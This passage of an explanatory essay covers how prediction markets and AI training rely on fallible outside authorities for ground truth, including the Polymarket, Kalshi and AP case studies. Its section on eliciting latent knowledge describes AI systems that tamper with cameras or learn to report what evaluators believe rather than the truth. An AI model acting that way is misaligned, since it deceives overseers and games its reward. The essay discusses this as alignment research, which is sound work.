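# Delegating ground truth to outside authorities in forecasting and AI oversight

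## What it means to let someone else decide the answer

Ground truth is the answer people treat as correct when they score a forecast or train or test an AI system. The scorer seldom sees the event, so the answer usually comes from an outside authority, such as a newspaper, a measuring instrument, a panel, a court, a vote, a crowd of paid labellers, or another AI model. Delegating ground truth means agreeing in advance that this authority's verdict will count as the answer, even when the verdict is wrong.

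In March 2026, about $12 million worth of contracts on Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on future events, depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Under the rule reproduced in Accrue's *Who will Trump talk to in March?*, any conversation in person, by phone or by video counted, and the answer was to come from "a consensus of credible reporting". Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he answered "I have". Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. At the end of the month Polymarket announced that no consensus existed, and the traders who had bet on No collected the money (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*).

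*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI system that reads a piece of computer code and reports whether it is correct. A human engineer checks the code, and the system earns credit for matching the engineer's answer, but some code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Whether the two presidents spoke and whether the code works are both matters of fact, but the trader's payout and the AI system's grade depend on what a third party concluded.

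### Where the verdicts enter

A prediction market trades contracts that typically pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so people read a price of 16 cents as a 16% chance. The market pays out after the resolution, which is the official decision on the outcome. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how these markets settle, stresses that a wrong resolution not only misreports a fact but also pays the wrong side. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus collects probabilities instead of bets and grades them with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into points.

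In AI oversight, the verdict on a single item is a label, such as "correct", "harmful" or "better than the other answer". Testers compare a model's outputs with labels to measure how good it is, and developers train models on labels. People cannot label every output a model produces during training, so developers often use human labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdict a labeller would give. They then adjust the first model until its outputs receive favourable predicted verdicts. Alternatively, a person or another AI model, called a judge, grades individual outputs directly.

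Systems like the one in *AlphaBet* (2026) train a language model to forecast events, using the score on its forecasts as the training signal. If a question is resolved incorrectly, the model learns something false, whereas in a prediction market a trader could lose money.

### The arithmetic of a fallible authority

Suppose an event has probability p. When it has happened, the authority says yes with probability s (its sensitivity). When it has not happened, the authority says no with probability c (its specificity). A yes verdict can come about because the event happened and the authority caught it, which has probability s·p, or because nothing happened and the authority erred, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − p). The chance of a yes verdict is the sum:

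**q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)**

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it unchanged to AI judges.

An authority can be right on 97% of all questions and still be wrong on most of the ones where it says yes. For example, an event might happen on 2% of questions (p = 0.02), and the authority might correctly identify 95% of events (s = 0.95) and 97% of non-events (c = 0.97). Over 10,000 questions, the event happens 200 times and the authority catches 190 of them. It also says yes on 294 of the 9,800 questions where nothing happened. Of its 484 yes verdicts (q = 0.048), about 61% are therefore false. Rare events, such as a coup or a dangerous output from a mostly safe model, are the hardest to delegate because there are so many non-events on which the authority can wrongly say yes.

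A reward model that imitates a labeller with these error rates can also add errors of its own. If it miscopies the labeller's verdicts at the same rates, independently of the labeller's own mistakes, then q rises to about 0.075 and about 76% of the yes verdicts are false.

For common events, the authority instead says yes too seldom. With these error rates, q equals p only when p is 0.375, and q is too low whenever p is higher. An event with a 98% chance gets a yes verdict only 93% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the case of an AI judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7. This judge overstates the accuracy of models that answer fewer than 75% of questions correctly and understates the accuracy of models above 75%. It also multiplies differences in accuracy by s + c − 1, which is 0.6 here, so a true improvement from 50%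 to 60% appears as a rise from 60% to 66%.

Anyone who knows s and c can solve the formula for p: p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

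So the correction is only as good as the estimates of s and c, and estimating them requires a sample of items for which somebody has a better answer than the authority's. A laboratory assay supplies those answers for HIV tests, but nobody outside the two governments has them for a phone call between two presidents. Using error rates measured elsewhere is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that when an AI judge errs at different rates on two models, correcting both with the same s and c can bias the comparison, and the bias can be large when s + c − 1 is small.

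### Forecasting the verdict

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and a worse one by reporting anything else. The best known is the Brier score, which Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, write as 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Whoever computes the score has only the authority's verdict to put in for y. Since the verdict is yes with probability q, the expected score is

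**q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²**

Only the last term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r = q. The rule is still proper, but it elicits the forecaster's belief about the verdict. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) makes the same point about physical measurements. A proper score favors the forecast that matches the distribution of the data used for checking, which differs from the distribution of the hidden truth whenever the data contain errors.

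How hard does this push? In the example with p = 0.02, a forecaster who stubbornly reports p gives up (0.0284)², or less than a thousandth of a point per question, which hardly anyone would notice. A market is less forgiving. A contract that pays a dollar on a yes verdict is worth 4.8 cents there, so a trader who sells it for 2 cents, on the correct view that the event has a 2% chance, loses 2.8 cents on average each time. And when the authority errs on one particular question, even the Brier score bites: a forecaster who gave 99% to a Trump–Xi conversation because Trump had confirmed it would have scored 0.02 out of 1. (If s and c are both 0.999, on the other hand, q is 0.021 and the whole distinction can be ignored.)

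The Trump–Xi market suggests that traders understand this. Polymarket sends its disputed questions to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. On the evening of March 29, the price of Yes began to climb, and it peaked at 96.5%. According to Devor, the apparent cause was that a holder with roughly a tenth of the votes had announced a Yes vote in an online chat. After Polymarket published its clarification, dozens of voters switched and the odds flipped. Neither swing reflected new information about whether the two men had talked. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how, whenever a vote can decide the outcome, the price combines the chance of the event with expectations about the adjudication, and a casual reader cannot separate them.

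One remedy is to tell the authority to judge what actually happened. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus asks question writers whether they want a forecast of a particular source or of the "true answer", and assumes the true answer unless they stress otherwise. That probably raises s and c, but somebody at Metaculus must still decide what the true answer was.

Liu and Chen instead propose a score with the same expected value as if the scorer had seen the event. Let S₁ be the points a report would earn if the event happened and S₀ the points if it did not. Let s be the probability that the authority says yes when the event happened, and c the probability that it says no when the event did not. One version of the score awards [c·S₁ − (1 − s)·S₀]/(s + c − 1) after a yes verdict and [s·S₀ − (1 − c)·S₁]/(s + c − 1) after a no. The authority's errors then cancel on average, and reporting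 one's actual probability p is again the best policy. But this method too requires known error rates that hold for the question at hand, and few one-off political questions meet that condition.

### What a model knows and what its labeller believes

Training an AI system on labels creates the same gap between event and verdict, but the system may have far more information than the labeller. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is the standard treatment of this problem. It describes a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would then record. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome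 looks good. Another model learns to predict those judgments, as a reward model does, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted judgment. But a plan that puts a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a picture in front of the camera, looks just as good as a plan that stops the thief.

But the predictor can only predict what a doctored camera will show if it represents the doctoring somewhere in its internal computation. This representation is the "latent knowledge" in the paper's title. ARC proposes attaching a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training it on scenes simple enough for the labellers to be confident of the answer. ARC hopes the reporter will then answer honestly about scenes that no labeller could follow.

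At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two always agree on the simple scenes, so training on those scenes favours neither. When a thief has fooled the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator is like the forecaster who reports q, except that it can tell in which cases the authority will be wrong. A single labelling mistake in the training data is enough to make training favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not.

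The Alignment Research Center (ARC) left open whether training would produce the simulator. Its method is to look for strategies that work in the worst case, and its report calls it "not obvious" which reporter would emerge. Later proposals met counterexamples of the same kind. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator can satisfy that by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

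Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. They also prove that the honest answers are the true ones for a capable enough system with enough information. But honesty and simulating the evaluator would do equally well in training, so good behaviour there doesn't show which policy the system has learned.

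The result is stated only as a possibility, and the risk is not quantified. It also assumes an idealized system that behaves optimally under any change of circumstances, and it covers only strategies that do not favour one capable system over another. It therefore does not apply to methods that look inside the model or otherwise give honest reporters an advantage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is one attempt to provide such an advantage. Developers train a language model under oversight of openly varying quality, so that when they use it they can ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. This raises the same question of generalization, because the model must extrapolate to an evaluator it has never encountered.

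### Capture, lag and disagreement

The formula treats s and c as fixed, the verdict as prompt and the authority as single. Real authorities depart from all of this.

**Capture** occurs when someone with a stake in a verdict distorts it through money, threats, appointment, tampering or optimization. In the Trump–Xi vote, two UMA holders who had bet on No voted No. UMA's founder told Devor that conflicted votes like these had not changed any outcome, so the case shows a conflict of interest but not a distorted verdict. The SmartVault's doctored camera would be full capture even without a bribe, because searching for plans that score well is enough to produce the tampering. Capture is especially harmful to the arithmetic because s and c then vary with how much money or reward depends on the answer, and error rates measured on low-stakes items no longer apply.

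**Lag** is the time between an event and a verdict that can no longer change. A UMA vote adds 48 to 96 hours, and trading continues throughout. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) distinguishes four delays: the wait for a source to publish, the wait for someone to propose an outcome, the time that disputes take, and the time until the money moves. It notes that two markets with identical payouts can differ in all four.

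**Disagreement** occurs when authorities of equal standing give different verdicts on the same item. The rapper Cardi B danced during the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing along, so it was unclear whether she had performed. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, found the outcome ambiguous and settled its contract at the last price before it had paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, according to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026). Polymarket resolved its own contract to Yes. Users disputed that decision, but it still stood in early March, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Even a forecaster who knew exactly what would happen on stage would have needed to know which company's contract they were forecasting.

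### Consistent or correct

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that labels every response "correct", so s = 1 and c = 0. It gives every model a score of 100% and never contradicts itself, and ten copies of it would always agree. Yet its verdicts carry no information, so s + c − 1 = 0 in the formula.

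A high rate of correct verdicts can mislead in much the same way. With an event probability of 0.02, an authority that always says no is right 98% of the time. The authority in the worked example is right only 97% of the time, but it catches 190 of every 200 events. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick the one that never detects an event, so s and c need to be measured separately.

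An authority's mistakes can do more harm in training when they are consistent. If an engineer overlooks faults at random, a model cannot learn which ones will slip through. If the engineer always passes code with one particular hidden fault, the model can learn that pattern and earn more credit by following it. Friedl and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, every system that is fully capable in their sense becomes a simulator of the evaluator, and training can no longer produce the honest one.

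## Writing the rule that names the authority

A resolution rule states which event counts, which authority decides and by when. Two people who agree on every fact about an event can still disagree about how a question should resolve because they interpret the rule's wording differently.

### The parts of a rule

In spring 2026 Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any of its more than 800,000 bitcoins. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by December 31, 2026?*, a web page tracking one of these markets, preserves an April copy of the rule. The contract paid Yes if the company sold "any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the date in the title, and No otherwise. The primary source was information from the company and from the public record of bitcoin transactions, with a consensus of credible reporting as backup.

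The rule had an event, a deadline, a named source and a fallback, but no date by which the evidence had to be public. Polymarket's general policies add the power to clarify the rule later.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking the definition of an event with the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test: someone who sees the future should be able to say definitively whether the criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test, and so did the question of whether Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. Polymarket counted her presence on stage as enough, according to the law firm Steptoe. One of Kalshi's contracts on officials leaving office is more explicit. It covers resignation, removal, recall and the end of a term but excludes medical leave.

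**The source.** Polymarket Guide's *Resolution Sources* distinguishes among markets that depend on a single source, such as Rotten Tomatoes or the Federal Register, markets that accept any of several select sources, and markets that rely on a consensus of credible reporting. A single source works best when the market is about what that source publishes, such as a film's Rotten Tomatoes score, because the source can hardly be wrong about that. For wars and diplomacy, Polymarket usually needs the flexibility of a consensus, but then someone has to judge how much reporting is enough, as in the Trump–Xi market.

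Metaculus checks whether forecasters are predicting the source or the "true answer", and this determines what happens when a source fails. A question about when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organization's behaviour, while a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year "according to NASA" is about the temperature. Metaculus wants fallback sources for questions of the second kind. If a source becomes defunct or inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question rules this out. In a 2022 filing, Kalshi reserved a similar power to replace a source after trading begins, provided the new one is "objective and verifiable".

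A deadline for a resignation could refer to the date it is announced, the date it is submitted, the date it takes effect or the day the person actually leaves. One set of Kalshi terms lists all four and uses the effective date by default. On Metaculus, a question about when something will happen resolves to the date the criteria were met, even if conclusive evidence arrives later.

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. They generally reject proposed questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which in practice favours events with a convenient published source.

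### Withholding an answer

Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the text doesn't cover them, for example because a key assumption failed. Neither kind of question affects scores.

This is only harmless if the decision to withhold an answer doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. Metaculus warns about questions with a clear route to Yes and none to No. Suppose an event has probability p, every occurrence leads to a Yes, and a fraction k of non-occurrences lead to annulment. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster then does best by reporting

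**p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − k)]**

With p = 0.2 and k = 0.9, that is 71%. The forecaster is answering honestly about the questions that will be scored, but the figure will badly mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of the event.

A prediction market still has to distribute the money when it can't determine an outcome. Polymarket can pay 50 cents to each side, which favors whoever bought the cheaper side. Someone who bought Yes at 10 cents gains 40 cents, and the person who bought No at 90 cents loses 40. Some Kalshi contracts instead settle at the last traded price, which roughly preserves the value of traders' positions but doesn't reward them for having been right.

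### Letter and intent

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. People who forecast accept a method of scoring. If two diligent readers understand the text differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to different questions. Following the text closely keeps such cases rare. It also leaves the authority less room to favour one side, which matters more when the authority or its friends have money on the outcome. Polymarket likewise tells traders that a market's rules, not its title, define how it resolves.

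The best argument for following a question's evident intent is that nobody can write a rule that covers every case. Metaculus gives the example "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese City by 2030?" Taken literally, the answer is already yes because of the 1945 bombings, but everybody understands that the question is about a future detonation. A literal reading would reward people for spotting a drafting error, and we would learn nothing about nuclear war from their forecasts. Polymarket made a similar choice in a market on what Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell would say at a press conference. One option was "Step/Stepping Down", and Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* reports that Polymarket excluded uses of the word "step" on its own.

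But somebody has to decide what the intent was, which is often less obvious than in the Japanese example. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but the question's author didn't know. Metaculus could have taken the question to be about the next such feature, but took it to be about the first and resolved it as Ambiguous.

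The right default seems to be to follow the rule's text and consider intent only when the text doesn't settle the question. But traders with opposite positions will disagree about when that is the case.

### Changing the rule after trading starts

Metaculus strongly discourages changing an open question, because people have already forecast on the old wording. Its administrators may still clarify a question that has just opened, has contradictory criteria, or needs a detail that doesn't substantially alter its meaning. If a question needs any other change, they may have to annul it.

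Polymarket posts clarifications under the heading "Additional context" when something unforeseen happens. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* says they often significantly influence how UMA, the system whose token holders vote on disputes, resolves a market. Very rarely, Polymarket promises in advance not to issue any, as it did for the market "Was Biden senile?".

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* counts 1,549 clarifications by question creators through November 2025, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions (0.7%). To see when they arrived, the study matches each one to the requests for an answer that Polymarket's software sent to UMA. This gives 1,711 pairs, because a dispute usually triggers a new request and a question can therefore have several. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Another 6% came after a reset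 and before the next proposal, and 3% came after UMA had settled the request.

The 83% is less alarming than it sounds because newer versions of the software typically send the request when they create the question. The figure therefore mostly means that Polymarket clarifies questions while they are open. Traders would want to know how many clarifications came after the event, when their author could see which side would benefit, but the study doesn't include the event dates needed to count them.

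### The Strategy market

On Monday, June 1, 2026, Strategy filed its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, disclosing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. This was its first disclosed sale since December 2022 and amounted to 0.0038% of its holdings. The Polymarket contract with a deadline of May 31 was still trading.

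Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm that disclosed a financial interest in Yes shares, gives the fullest account of what followed. Yes jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 shares at about 76 cents each, believing the profit was risk-free. At 1:00 p.m. Polymarket added a clarification that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame. Under the clarification, later confirmation would not count. The price of Yes then dropped below one cent in a matter of seconds.

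Traders twice challenged a proposed answer of No, which sent the question to UMA's token holders. Galaxy places the first proposal after the clarification, while Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that somebody proposed No before people noticed the filing. On June 3, about 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Estimates of the amount traded range from more than $60 million, in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), to Galaxy's $301 million.

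The argument for resolving No is that a market cannot resolve on information that didn't exist at its cutoff. This has some merit, because if evidence may arrive at any time, a No is never quite final. A company could reveal an old sale months later. Polymarket could have solved the problem by waiting for the company's next filing, but the rule didn't specify a waiting period.

Still, the text favours Yes. The market was about whether Strategy sold bitcoin by the deadline, and the rule named the company's own information as the primary source without requiring it to be public by then. In The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), a trader who said he had lost $500,000 asked why the market was still open on June 1 if confirmation had to come by May 31. Galaxy considers the clarification a retroactive rule change. It has an obvious interest in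 that view, but the copy of the rule from April supports the claim.

The clarification changed the event being forecast from a sale by May 31 to a sale made public by May 31. The probabilities of these events differ by the chance that a sale happens by the deadline but is disclosed after it. That chance may be small over a long period, but here the company sold in the last week of May and reported the sale the following Monday, so the answer depended entirely on which event counted.

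The case also raises doubts about who the authority was. Officially, Polymarket's clarifications are only guidance for UMA's voters, but Galaxy reports that voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one. If so, Polymarket's staff made the decision and the vote only ratified it.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on July 3. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the dollar per share that a Yes resolution would have paid. Polymarket had not publicly responded to the suit when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) appeared.

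### The Khamenei contract

In Kalshi's market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", by contrast, the rule covered what happened, but many traders seem not to have known about it. Kalshi listed the contract in January 2026. Under the terms quoted by InGame, if Khamenei left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death. Khamenei was killed on February 28. DL News reported that people who had bet on his departure expected a dollar per share, and that Kalshi pointed them to the terms.

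The clause changes what the price means. Let a be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline and d the chance that he dies in office first. If the price V stays steady until a death, the contract pays one dollar with probability a and V with probability d, so V = a + dV, which gives

**V = a / (1 − d)**

With a = 10% and d = 20%, a trader who has read only the title would pay up to 30 cents, since the leader has a 30% chance of leaving office, by death or otherwise. Under the actual terms, the contract is worth 12.5 cents. If the leader then dies, a trader who paid 30 cents loses more than half the stake despite correctly predicting his departure.

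In a post quoted by 404 Media, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the clause as a way "to prevent people from profiting from death". Metaculus also avoids questions about an individual's mortality, but accepts questions about when a named official will stop serving, even though a death could settle them. Its forecasters don't exchange money, so it has less reason to make an exception for death. Kalshi's own contracts vary in how they handle death. Some use the last traded price, one allows a "last fair price" at the exchange's sole discretion, and another provides that death does not count as leaving office.

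Mansour maintained that the rules had not changed. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* confirms that the clause was in the terms Kalshi had filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. But InGame describes a series of conflicting clarifications, and the clause's reference price was also open to dispute. DL News describes the price Kalshi used as the last one before official confirmation of the death, which may differ from the last price before the death itself if people trade on early reports. Kalshi reimbursed fees and net losses, which cost it $2.2 million.

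That did not satisfy everyone, since a trader who recovers a loss still misses the expected winnings. On March 5, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman filed a proposed class action in federal court in California (*Risch v Kalshi complaint*, 2026). Itay Golan filed another, which alleges that Kalshi marketed the contract to ordinary users as a straightforward bet on whether Khamenei would leave office (*Golan v Kalshi complaint*, 2026). The allegations concern how Kalshi presented the rule as much as what was in it.

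US law has long required regulated exchanges such as Kalshi to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC's 2012 guidance also asked that their cash settlement values be reliable, publicly available and timely. Polymarket now has a regulated US exchange, but the Strategy contract traded on its separate international one. Galaxy argues that a vote among token holders who may have bets on the outcome could not meet a US exchange's obligations. Those obligations address capture and bad sources, but they would have done little about the Khamenei dispute, in which nobody doubted that he was dead and the regulator already had the text.

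### Can better wording prevent disputes?

If vague wording causes disputes, a careful reader should be able to pick out the troublesome rules in advance. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether AI models could do this in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They used 549 Polymarket markets that users had disputed and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones. Each model saw the rule text, timestamps and twelve worked examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 57%, DeepSeek-V3.1 54%, Qwen-Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

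Even the best of these would make a poor warning system. Claude's precision and recall imply that it flagged 186 of the disputed markets and 109 of the others. In the full dataset, only 558 of 140,582 markets (about 0.4%) were disputed. At that rate, and with the same error rates, only about 7 of every 1,000 markets it flagged would be disputed.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the wording does not appear to be decisive and that disputes arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation, but the accuracy figures don't establish this. On 1,098 markets, a guesser's score would typically differ from 50% by about 1.5 percentage points, so GPT-4o's 40% is far too low to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, higher than Claude's. The inputs therefore did contain information about disputes, though it may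 have been in the timestamps, and GPT-4o's predictions used that information the wrong way round. The models, all released in 2025 or earlier, were also given only a dozen examples, and newer ones might do better.

Predicting a dispute and preventing one are different tasks. In the Strategy series, the contracts for May 31, June 30 and December 31 shared the same rule, but the June and December contracts resolved to Yes without a dispute. No reader could have predicted from the wording alone that the May contract would be disputed, because the dispute depended on a sale in the last week of May and a filing on June 1. Yet one more sentence, stating whether a sale disclosed after the deadline counts, would have removed the main point of contention.

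Galaxy proposes something close to this. Every market would state at the outset whether the date of the event or of its confirmation governs, and what standard of evidence applies, and no clarification could change either after people have placed bets. That would deal with disputes about timing, which are common enough for a writer to anticipate. A complete ban on substantive changes would be less workable, because some rules will have gaps that nobody foresaw, and the platform would then have to annul the market or enforce a result that nobody intended.

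Galaxy also wants automatic resolution for outcomes that a filing or price feed can verify. Hyperliquid, a rival trading platform, already settles its outcome markets with automated software and no token vote, according to The Defiant. Automation would have kept voters with a stake in the outcome out of the Strategy decision, but the company's filing showed a sale dated May and a disclosure dated June, and the programmer would have had to choose which date to use.

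## Press reports, maps and instruments as the authority

Resolution rules often name sources that never agreed to settle bets. Reporters write for their readers, military analysts draw maps for people following a war, and weather services measure temperatures partly so that aircraft can take off and land safely. Platforms rely on these publishers because their information is public, free and usually right. But the publishers have no obligation to traders, and they may use a word loosely or correct a figure months later. Until recently, few of them had reason to expect that a stranger would profit from falsifying their work.

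### How the Associated Press calls an election

The United States has no federal body that tallies the votes and declares a winner. Meir's *How does AP call races?* recounts that the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports other outlets republish, took on the job in the mid-19th century with the election of Zachary Taylor. Formal government announcements often come weeks after the vote, according to an older AP explainer, so most people learn the result from the press.

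AP begins by collecting votes through stringers (local part-time reporters) in all 50 states, while other staff take figures from state and county websites and electronic feeds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* (2020). AP also surveys voters. OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) says AP can call a lopsided race when the polls close, before officials have counted many ballots, but only if the survey confirms what AP expected from past results and pre-election data.

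In all other races, AP's analysts ask whether anyone behind the leader can still catch up. Suppose there are two candidates, the leader is ahead by L votes, and U ballots remain uncounted. To win, the trailing candidate needs more than this share of the remaining ballots:

**1/2 + L/(2U)**

A candidate who trails by 40,000 votes with 100,000 ballots left to count needs 70% of them to draw level. If those ballots come from counties where that candidate has been getting 55%, the race is over. The number of ballots left can be hard to establish, because election offices may not know how many postal ballots have yet to arrive. Journalists who know each state make the calls, and in the older explainer a decision desk in Washington signs off on the high-profile ones. AP doesn't name likely winners and declares a winner only when it is certain.

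AP declared winners in more than 5,000 contested races in the 2020 general election, according to MPR News' *FAQ* (2024). AP puts its accuracy that year at 99.9% overall and 100% for president and Congress, which implies about five wrong calls, all in races for other offices or ballot measures. Anyone can check these calls against the counts that officials eventually certify in every race. Few of the authorities that prediction markets use can be checked this well.

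The figure overstates AP's reliability a little, since many races are easy and a premature call can still turn out to be right. AP called Arizona for Joe Biden before 3 a.m. on the morning after the 2020 election. Biden's lead then shrank for days and ended at 10,457 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, so the call counts as correct even though it was nearly wrong.

Around 8 p.m. Eastern time on November 7, 2000, AP and the television networks mistakenly called Florida for Al Gore within minutes of one another. They all got exit polls and vote counts from the Voter News Service, which they jointly owned. The exit polls had overstated Gore's support, and the service had underestimated the absentee vote. AP and the networks withdrew the call about two hours later.

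Shortly after 2:15 a.m. the networks called Florida, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush, partly because a faulty count from Volusia County had subtracted more than 16,000 votes from Gore's total. They retracted this call too, around 4 a.m. AP, which was running its own vote count alongside the shared one, saw Bush's lead shrinking and never called the state for him, though he was eventually certified the winner by 537 votes.

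Polymarket's market on the 2024 presidential election would pay out once AP, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they still disagreed on inauguration day, whoever took office would count as the winner. Fox called the race at 1:47 a.m. and AP at 5:34, so requiring agreement made traders wait less than four extra hours.

In Florida in 2000, the same rule would have prevented the premature payout on Bush, because AP did not call the state for him that night. But AP, Fox and NBC had all called it for Gore earlier that evening, so a market on Florida would have wrongly paid out on Gore by about 8 p.m.

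### Three outlets or one wire report

Suppose three outlets each get 1% of stories wrong. If their errors are independent, all three get the same story wrong once in a million stories (0.01³). If they all repeat one wire report, all three are wrong whenever the report is wrong, which is once in a hundred stories.

Real outlets check some things themselves and copy others. If they rely on a common report for a fraction w of stories and check the rest independently, the chance that all three are wrong is

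**0.01w + 0.000001(1 − w)**

When w is 10%, this is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure for independent outlets. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared reports. Adding a fourth outlet that uses the same wire reports does not reduce that risk, so a rule's author should count separate sources of evidence instead of outlets.

Polymarket's three election authorities were fairly good by this standard, but not fully independent. In 2024, AP and Fox used the same voter survey, while NBC used exit polls from another consortium. Each had its own decision desk, which protects against a hasty judgment but not against bad data.

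Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real event. If each of three outlets independently fails to report 5% of true events, at least one will miss a given event about 14% of the time. In the earlier arithmetic, requiring agreement raises the specificity c and lowers the sensitivity s. This matters little for a presidential election, because any missing reports appear within a few hours. But if only one newspaper covers a minor event, a rule requiring three reports would produce a false No.

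### When a bet turns on a reporter's wording

One Polymarket contract would pay Yes holders if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. On June 24 he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. The contract was to be settled by a consensus of credible reporting, and many outlets called the outfit a suit.

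Traders disputed the outcome, and Polymarket announced that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. In early July the token holders who decide its disputes settled on No. By then people had traded more than $200 million worth of the contract.

Everyone could see the photographs, so people disagreed only about whether to call the outfit a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy thought it met the technical definition but was not what most people would picture. Reporters covering a summit had presumably not considered the definition so closely and used "suit" as the obvious short description.

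Under the rule's wording, Yes had the better case on whether Zelensky wore a suit, because the rule named the press as the authority and much of the press had called his outfit a suit. But counting those articles would have overstated the certainty, since outlets that write "suit" casually, sometimes copying an agency caption, are not making independent findings. The press would have been a reasonable authority on whether Zelensky attended the summit. To settle whether he wore a suit, the rule needed either a definition, such as a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth, or a named person to decide.

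Nobody is known to have pressured the reporters in The Hague, but Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, did come under pressure over a report. On March 10, 2026, during the Iran war, he reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, with more than $14 million in trades. Intercepted missiles did not count, so a trader holding No could win if the object that landed was debris from an interception and not an intact missile.

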